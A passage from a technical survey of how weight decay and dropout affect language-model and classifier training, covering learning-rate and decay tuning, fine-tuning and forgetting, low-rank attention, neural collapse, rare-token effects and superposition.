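Most sweeps of λ change the effective learning rate and the weight norm together. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a tuning method that separates them. Beam is a language model with 501 billion weights, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, making an average of 1.73 passes over the data.

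At equilibrium, the relative size of a step depends only on ηλ, while the weight norm is proportional to η/√(2ηλ). On smaller versions of the model, Reflection AI tuned the two in turn:

1. They multiplied η by a factor α and the product ηλ by α². The effective learning rate changes by α, and the predicted norm stays the same.
2. They then kept ηλ at its best value and multiplied only η by a factor between 0.5 and 1.4. The norm changes, and the effective learning rate stays the same.

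The loss had a clear minimum in the first sweep. In the second it was generally flat, and Reflection AI concluded that this stage was unnecessary. This is expected if decay works through the size of the steps. However, Beam's architecture suits that explanation because it normalises the input and output of every attention and feed-forward part, so later computation cancels most changes in weight scale. Ordinary pre-norm transformers cancel less of the change.

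Reflection AI scaled ηλ in proportion to the batch size and to D^(−0.64), which is fairly close to the D^(−0.5) implied by the rule of Bergsma and colleagues for a fixed model. The final run had a peak η of 0.00076 and a peak ηλ of 0.00018, so λ ≈ 0.24.

### Scaled weight decay for Muon

Beam's decay also weakened faster than its learning rate, following the square of the schedule. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) tested the same rule with Muon and credits Defazio with proposing it earlier. Ordinary decay shrinks the weights by a fraction η_t·λ at step t, where η_t is the current learning rate. Scaled decay multiplies this fraction by η_t/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate. When the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, ordinary decay is at a tenth of its peak strength and scaled decay is at a hundredth.

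Apte argues that constant decay moves the point where training settles. If the loss is ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1, gradient descent with constant decay ends at w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. With scaled decay it reaches the true minimum at 1, if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough. Apte proved versions of this for SGD and Muon, but the proofs are about training that runs forever, and real runs stop with the learning rate still well above zero.

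In four mixture-of-experts models with 30 to 310 million active weights, scaled decay reached ordinary Muon's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps. Apte used λ = 0.1 and the same peak learning rate for both methods. In the largest model, the weights stayed roughly the same size under scaled decay but shrank by about 60% from their peak under constant decay.

That shrinkage suggests a simpler explanation than a shifted minimum, which is that the baseline may have ended with steps that were too large. The nominal learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the run, but the effective learning rate fell by a factor of only about 4 because the weights shrank too. If the final steps were too large, a smaller λ would have helped the baseline.

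### What tuning the baseline did to the gain

Xin tested this with 81 runs on small mixture-of-experts models. Xin tuned η and ηλ together for each method at the smallest size, but only ηλ at the two larger sizes. The loss is in bits per byte of text.

| Active weights (millions) | Advantage of scaled decay at shared settings | Advantage after tuning ηλ for each method | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
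| 1.9 | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 | 0.031 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0 | 0.024 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The shared settings were too strong for both methods, and much too strong for constant decay, whose best ηλ at the smallest size was about a fifth of the shared value. After both η and ηλ were fully tuned at that size, the other method's advantage over constant decay was 0.0026, and the computation saving fell from a factor of 1.52 to 1.03.

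The remaining advantage is probably real, since scaled decay did better with all four random seeds at the smallest model size. It is less certain whether the advantage grows with model size, because the two larger sizes had one seed each and some of the best values lay outside the range that Xin tested. Apte's models were up to 20 times larger than Xin's largest, so the re-test does not show how much of Apte's gain would remain after tuning.

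The same problem can affect any sweep that compares two methods at one setting. Yuan and colleagues had found a hidden difference of this kind between Muon and Hyperball, which holds the weight norm fixed. A scaling rule does not remove the problem. Xin fitted a rule for the best ηλ to the two smaller sizes, and its predictions for the largest size were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using the predicted values raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, nearly half of the tuned advantage at that size.

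### Decay and later fine-tuning

Han and colleagues tested whether the λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with λ ranging from 0 to as high as 10, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Six were reasoning tasks with worked solutions, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the model to respond safely to harmful requests.

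The table compares the best values tested with those given by the rule of thumb derived from Bergsma and colleagues, which uses each run's batch size and peak learning rate. The last column refers to the average over the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | λ from the rule | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
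| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The rule's predictions are all within a factor of four, and it correctly predicts values well above 0.1 for the shorter runs. Its prediction for the longest run is too high, possibly because the learning rate stayed at its peak for longer in that run, which increases the total decay at a given λ.

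In four of the five groups, the λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the λ that gave the lowest validation loss. The exception is weak evidence, because Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 on the model with 4 billion weights. The conflict is clearest in the long OLMo-2 run, where validation loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks before fine-tuning also fell as λ rose, from 61% to 60% to 56%. After fine-tuning, however, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the model trained at λ = 0.1.

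Models pretrained with stronger weight decay may do better after fine-tuning because smaller weights change direction faster at the same learning rate. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 would shrink the equilibrium norm by a factor of about 3. On two of the datasets, Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate over a factor of 6, along with the batch size and weight decay. Models pretrained with stronger decay still did better when each had its own best fine-tuning settings, so step size is unlikely to be the whole reason. The pattern also held at three pretraining learning rates.

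Han and colleagues suggest instead that stronger decay produces representations that are easier to use for new tasks. They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to sort news articles by topic. These classifiers were generally more accurate at every layer when pretraining used a larger λ, and the models with the most accurate classifiers tended to do best after fine-tuning.

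That is a correlation, as Han and colleagues point out, because nobody changed the representations while holding everything else constant. The evidence that λ affects later performance is stronger, since λ was the only setting that differed between the runs.

Stronger decay has a cost as well. Models that learned the new tasks better sometimes lost more of what they could do before fine-tuning.

### Forgetting the training data

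Han and colleagues also measured the gap between the finished model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this gap narrowed steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1.0, even though the models had seen the training text only once.

A narrower gap could come from lower capacity or from the network forgetting what it learned early in training. With the learning-rate schedule of these runs, weight decay alone would shrink an update made at the start of training to about 73% of its size by the end at λ = 0.1, and to about 4% at λ = 1.0.

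Forgetting is easier to measure with text planted in the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion weights, then compared the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on held-back questions. A model with 774 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, scored 49% on the held-back questions, 65% on questions that appeared 4 times in its training data and 96% on questions that appeared 144 times.

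Further training erased most or all of the advantage from training on benchmark questions. One model with 124 million weights was trained on the questions early and then on clean text. After about 100 tokens of further training per weight, even questions repeated 144 times gave no measurable benefit. In another test, a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion weights gained 17 percentage points in accuracy after training on benchmark questions four times. After 25,000 more steps of ordinary training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

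Bordt and colleagues repeated the small-model experiment with four values of λ. Larger values sped up forgetting, but models also forgot without decay. Forgetting was also faster than decay alone would shrink the old updates, presumably because new updates overwrite them. Cumulative decay therefore sets a minimum rate of forgetting. Bordt and colleagues estimate from published training settings that large models such as Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

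Forgetting may also explain why training on repeated data requires a much larger λ. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest overfitting on questions repeated throughout training, stronger even than on questions used near the end. With the batch size that Ni and colleagues used for models of 1 billion weights, one pass through 1 billion tokens takes about 1,900 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the fading time is 50,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 1,700 for λ = 3. Only the stronger decay would let much of a passage's effect fade before the passage was repeated. None of these studies tested this conjecture.

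### Dropout in single-pass pretraining

Training with a single pass over the data leaves little overfitting for dropout to reduce. Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout still helps in that setting. They pretrained BERT-base, which predicts hidden words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They applied dropout to the attention and feed-forward parts at rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

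They also tested early dropout, which applies dropout only during the first 35% of training. Earlier work had reported that this helps networks that underfit, meaning they have trouble fitting even their training data. A language model trained in a single pass over its data seems a natural candidate.

The models without dropout did best on every measure of ability. They had the lowest loss, and the Pythia models were better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. After fine-tuning, BERT pretrained without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also did worse than no dropout, and higher drop rates hurt performance more. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on during fine-tuning for every model, because fine-tuning took more than one pass through the question-answering data.

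Liu, Bauer and Manning also edited facts stored in the BERT models. An editing method that changes the weights using gradients succeeded more often on models trained without dropout. A second method, which changes the internal vectors, worked equally well on models trained with and without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change more places. The averaged dropout penalty in simple networks is consistent with this, because it is lowest when the computation is spread across many units.

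The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion weights, and Liu, Bauer and Manning did not measure how the loss from dropout changes with model size. They expect the result to hold for pretraining in similar settings.

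## Measurements inside trained networks: rank, class geometry and shared neurons

Researchers have also measured the rank of the weight matrices, the arrangement of the classes and the way features share neurons in trained networks. Some varied only the regulariser, while others only inspected finished networks, where any other part of training could have produced the patterns they found.

### Low rank in attention layers

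An attention layer contains two products of weight matrices with no non-linearity between the factors. The query and key matrices together determine the attention scores, and the value and output matrices together determine what the layer adds to the running vector h. By the balancing argument, an L2 penalty on the factors favours a low-rank product at the best solution, but language model training usually stops long before reaching it.

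Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that the pressure towards low rank starts much earlier. If the product is written as ABᵀ, weight decay exponentially shrinks the difference between AᵀA and BᵀB, just as it gradually balances a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Once the difference is zero, the L2 penalty equals a penalty on the nuclear norm of ABᵀ. The proof assumes very small steps and weights that stay bounded.

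In a linear network with uncorrelated inputs, weight decay on the factors lowers the target's singular values as dropout does, subtracting λ from each and stopping at zero. With λ = 0.5, singular values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The same penalty on an unfactored matrix gives 0.67, 0.4 and 0.13, so the rank stays at three.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the rank of trained networks as the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. For singular values of 10, 5, 4 and 1, the first three make up 95%, so this pseudo-rank is 0.75. They trained with AdamW and varied λ only in the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both products in a small transformer that recalled pairs of tokens, a language model with 125 million weights and a vision transformer.

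They also varied weight decay separately in the language model's attention and feed-forward layers. The table shows the model's perplexity on test text, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so lower is better.

| λ in feed-forward layers | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

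Most of the gain came from decay on the feed-forward layers. Decay on the attention layers helped slightly at 0.1 and less at 0.25, although the rank kept falling. Low rank in attention is therefore unlikely to be the main reason decay helped this model.

Han and colleagues repeated the measurement on larger models and found a weaker effect. In their OLMo-2 models, λ = 0.1 left both products close to full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but barely changed that of the value–output product. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product stayed stable up to λ = 1.0. Above that, the rank collapsed and performance dropped sharply. The two studies differ in model size, length of training and architecture, any of which could explain why the usual coefficient had less effect in the larger models.

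Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower query–key rank helps later fine-tuning by keeping a model from fitting noise in its pretraining text. But stronger weight decay also made the models' internal representations easier to classify, and no experiment changed the rank alone. Kobayashi and colleagues point to earlier work in which lowering the rank of attention matrices after training mostly hurt a model's reasoning.

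Kobayashi and colleagues also inspected Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, but did not train a version without weight decay. The model's paired matrices were nearly balanced, as their theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because wide matrices with random starting weights of the same scale are nearly balanced before training.

### Neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier compares each image's feature vector, the activations of the layer below, with one weight vector per class. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described a pattern that appears when training continues long after the classifier fits its training set. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

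- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For three classes this is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, and for ten it is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.

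Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, studied how batch normalisation and weight decay produce this pattern. Let α be the root-mean-square length of the feature vectors and β that of the class weight vectors. If both are limited, the lowest possible classification loss is

ln(1 + (C − 1) · e^(−αβC/(C − 1)))

For ten classes, the minimum loss is 1.38 at αβ = 1 and 0.034 at αβ = 5. Only the collapsed arrangement reaches this minimum, and Pan and Cao proved that most classes must be near collapse when the loss is close enough to it. Without a limit on the length of its vectors, a network can lower its loss by lengthening them, so a low loss is weak evidence about their angles.

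Batch normalisation and weight decay together provide the limit. A batch normalisation layer with no shift, placed just before the last layer, sets α to the length of its scale vector γ, and weight decay keeps γ and the last layer's weights small. No later normalisation cancels the scale of γ or these weights, so decay does restrict what the network can compute.

The guarantee strengthens as λ rises, but it is far too weak for ordinary training. It contains the factor (Ce/λ)^(κC), where κ is a small constant that the theorem does not specify. Even with κ = 0.1, ten classes and λ = 0.005, the theorem guarantees an average same-class cosine of at least 0.9 in nine of the ten classes only if the loss is within about two billionths of its minimum.

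Pan and Cao varied batch normalisation and weight decay in fully connected networks trained on synthetic data and in VGG image classifiers trained on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Collapse was strongest with batch normalisation and fairly strong decay. With batch normalisation, collapse increased smoothly with the decay strength λ as long as the network still fitted its training data. Stronger decay had an unstable effect or reduced collapse in networks without batch normalisation.

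Batch normalisation also changes the effective learning rate, so comparing networks with and without it does not isolate the effect of feature length. In a more direct test, networks were trained on synthetic data with γ fixed at different sizes. Smaller γ gave stronger collapse in every configuration except one, where collapse was almost complete at every size.

The theory's predictions were less accurate with 1,000 classes. On small ImageNet images, stronger decay in VGG networks with batch normalisation drew the images of each class together, as predicted, but it also raised the cosine between different classes, which the theory predicted would fall. Results for a ResNet matched the prediction. Pan and Cao conclude that with many classes, the course of optimisation can matter more than their bound, which doesn't account for it.

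### Rare classes and rare tokens

Pan and Cao assume that every class has the same number of examples. When class sizes are very unequal, the weight vectors of the rare classes can merge, so the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart. Even with balanced data, particular classes can be harmed while the average remains good.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), showed that the regularisation strength with the best average accuracy can badly hurt some classes. In one experiment, adding random-crop data augmentation while pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet cut its later accuracy on one class of the iNaturalist dataset from 70% to 30%. They also saw accuracy drop on individual classes with weight decay.

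In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues re-examined the augmentation results, in which individual ImageNet classes lost up to 20% in accuracy. They used better annotations that allow several correct labels per image. Without these, a classifier that names a second object in a picture can be marked wrong. Their study does not test weight decay.

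Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, varied weight decay in language models with 270 million to 3 billion weights. For a language model, each possible next token is a class, and some classes are far more common than others. Pinto and colleagues trained on film reviews for 10,000 steps and compared the ordinary average loss with a balanced loss that counts every distinct token equally. If a common token appears 99 times with a loss of 0.01 each time, and a rare one appears once with a loss of 1, the ordinary average is about 0.02, but the balanced loss is about 0.5.

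| λ | Average training loss | Balanced training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

As λ increased from 0 to 1, the average loss rose by a third and the balanced loss rose to about 2.5 times its value at λ = 0. The loss rose most for tokens that appeared one to three times in the data and hardly changed for the most frequent ones. One plausible reason is that decay shrinks a rare token's weights at every step, while few examples push them back up.

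At the usual λ = 0.1 the difference was small. The runs also differ greatly from single-pass pretraining, because the smaller models were trained on 25,000 reviews about 26 times and predicted over 98% of the training tokens correctly. So a higher training loss on rare tokens may partly reflect less memorisation, which could be desirable. The experiment shows that decay affects tokens unequally, but it is weak evidence that decay makes models worse at rare words in new text.

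### Superposition under weight decay

A layer with m units can have at most m perpendicular directions. Networks often seem to represent many more than m features, where a feature is a property of the input such as a word or a topic. They do this by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates others. The interference stays manageable if most features are usually absent.

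Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how weight decay affects superposition in a toy model adapted from work at Anthropic. The model compresses n features into m numbers and then reconstructs them:

y = ReLU(WWᵀx + b)

Each row of W is the direction of one feature. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and some features are much more common than others.

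The experiments used models with 1,000 features, widths m from 10 to 100 and decay coefficients from −1 to 1. Positive coefficients shrink the rows of the weight matrix, while negative ones pull each row's length towards 1. After training, most rows had a length near 0 or near 1, so counting the rows near 1 gives the number of stored features. With small or negative coefficients, the models stored nearly all the features (strong superposition). With large positive coefficients, they stored only about the m most frequent features (weak superposition).

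A rough calculation with an L2 penalty shows why. Storing a feature takes a row of length about 1, which adds λ/2 to the penalty however rare the feature is. Leaving it out raises the loss by 4pᵢ/3 in this model. For a feature active in one example in a thousand, that increase is about 0.0013. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.005, so dropping the feature gives a lower total of loss and penalty.

The degree of superposition determines how the loss falls as the network gets wider:

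- **Weak superposition.** The loss comes from the features the model left out, so it depends on how common they are. If there are very many features and their frequencies fall as 1/i^1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%.
- **Strong superposition.** The loss comes from overlap between features. When 1,000 directions of equal length share 100 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least 0.009. In 50 dimensions it is at least 0.019. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequencies fall faster than about 1/i^1.5, the loss falls faster still.

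Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The squared overlaps between the rows of their output matrices fell roughly as 1/m. After subtracting a constant for each dataset and model family, the loss fell as m^(−0.91). Both results are consistent with strong superposition, but nobody varied weight decay in these models. The models reached strong superposition without the negative weight decay used in the toy runs, and Liu and colleagues did not establish why.

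They suggest that weight decay suppresses superposition and that encouraging superposition could make smaller models as good as larger ones. In the GPT-2 runs of D'Angelo and colleagues, however, weight decay with ordinary coefficients lowered the training loss, which is evidence against this suggestion at those coefficients. The toy model also has no normalisation layers, attention or depth, so the scale of its weights matters more directly than in a transformer.

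### Shared structure between features

The features in that toy model occur independently, but real features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore trained a similar network on the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia.

Overlap can help when words occur together. Suppose two words always appear together. If each has its own direction of length 1, the sum of squared weights is 2. If both share one direction with a squared length of 0.5, each word contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed at 1 and the sum of squared weights is only 1. This arrangement fails if one word appears alone, because the network reconstructs both words at 0.5.

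Storing d features separately in m dimensions and filtering out the interference takes a sum of squared weights of about d. Keeping only the m main patterns of co-occurrence takes a sum of m. With 10,000 words as the features and 800 dimensions, the second solution's weight decay penalty is 12.5 times smaller.

Prieto and colleagues varied the width and the weight decay. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports or personal names, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added decay. They judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, which can distort distances. The months formed a circle that matched how often they occur together, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The circles in networks that grokked modular addition need a different explanation, because the numbers in that task do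 not occur together in any pattern.

Both toy models are consistent with the explanation that weight decay penalises each feature a network stores. The network then minimises the total loss by dropping rare features if the features are independent, or by storing what they share if they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each solution occurs, and their network uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, which language models generally do not.

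### Dropout: more neurons per feature, fewer features

Dropout favours networks that store the same information in several units. If dropout removes each unit with probability one half, a feature carried by a single unit is lost half the time, while a feature that can be recovered from any one of four units is lost only one time in sixteen.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024) made this argument for whole networks in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry, and suppose dropout removes a fraction D of the units in each of N layers. Without redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of the remaining information, so C(1 − D)ᴺ gets through. With enough redundancy, each layer can restore what the previous one lost, so about C(1 − D) gets through. For D = 0.2 and N = 10, these amounts are 11% and 80% of C. Redundant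 coding also tends to make units polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features.

They varied the dropout rate from 0% to 80% in a convolutional network that reconstructs images, and measured how the variance of its activations was spread over perpendicular directions. The variance along the k-th direction fell roughly as a power of k. With an exponent of −0.7, the tenth direction has a fifth of the variance of the first, and with −1 it has a tenth. Higher dropout generally made the exponent more negative, so fewer directions carried most of the variation, as expected from redundancy. In later layers the variance did not follow a power law closely, so the exponent is only a rough summary there.

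Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions at a time, each of which researchers treat as a feature. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

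Four equally active features give F = 4, and four features with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F of about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition.

They trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units to decide whether sums of bits were odd or even, at drop rates from 0 to 0.9. F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as dropout increased, and fell most sharply in narrow networks. Accuracy also fell, so some of the decrease in F may reflect features the networks failed to learn.

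This seems to contradict Marshall and Kirchner, because redundancy might be expected to require more superposition. Bereska and colleagues propose that the two results concern different things. Polysemanticity is how many features each unit responds to, and superposition is how many distinct features the whole layer stores. If a layer of 64 units can store 64 features with one unit each, it can store only 32 if each feature needs two. A unit can still respond to several features when each feature is spread over many units. A wide layer has spare units for the copies, which fits the weaker effect of dropout there. But the two measurements come from different networks and tasks, and no experiment here tracked both quantities in one network, so this explanation remains a proposal.

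### How far to trust a feature count

F can also fall while the number of features stays the same. In the four-feature example it fell from 4 to 2.6 only because one feature became more active than the others. Dropout could therefore lower F by making the features' activity less equal, without removing any feature.

The count also depends on the sparse autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues varied its size and the strength of the penalty that keeps few of its features active. As the autoencoder grew, F levelled off if the penalty was sufficiently strong, but kept rising if it was weak, because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces. An extremely strong penalty suppressed features altogether.

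The method works well where the true features are known. Across 100 toy models that represented 20 features with 5 units, F from the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the model's own weights. This check isn't possible in larger networks. The method also assumes that each feature is a separate direction that contributes independently, which fits poorly with correlated words or months arranged in a circle. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with identical autoencoder settings, as in their dropout experiment.
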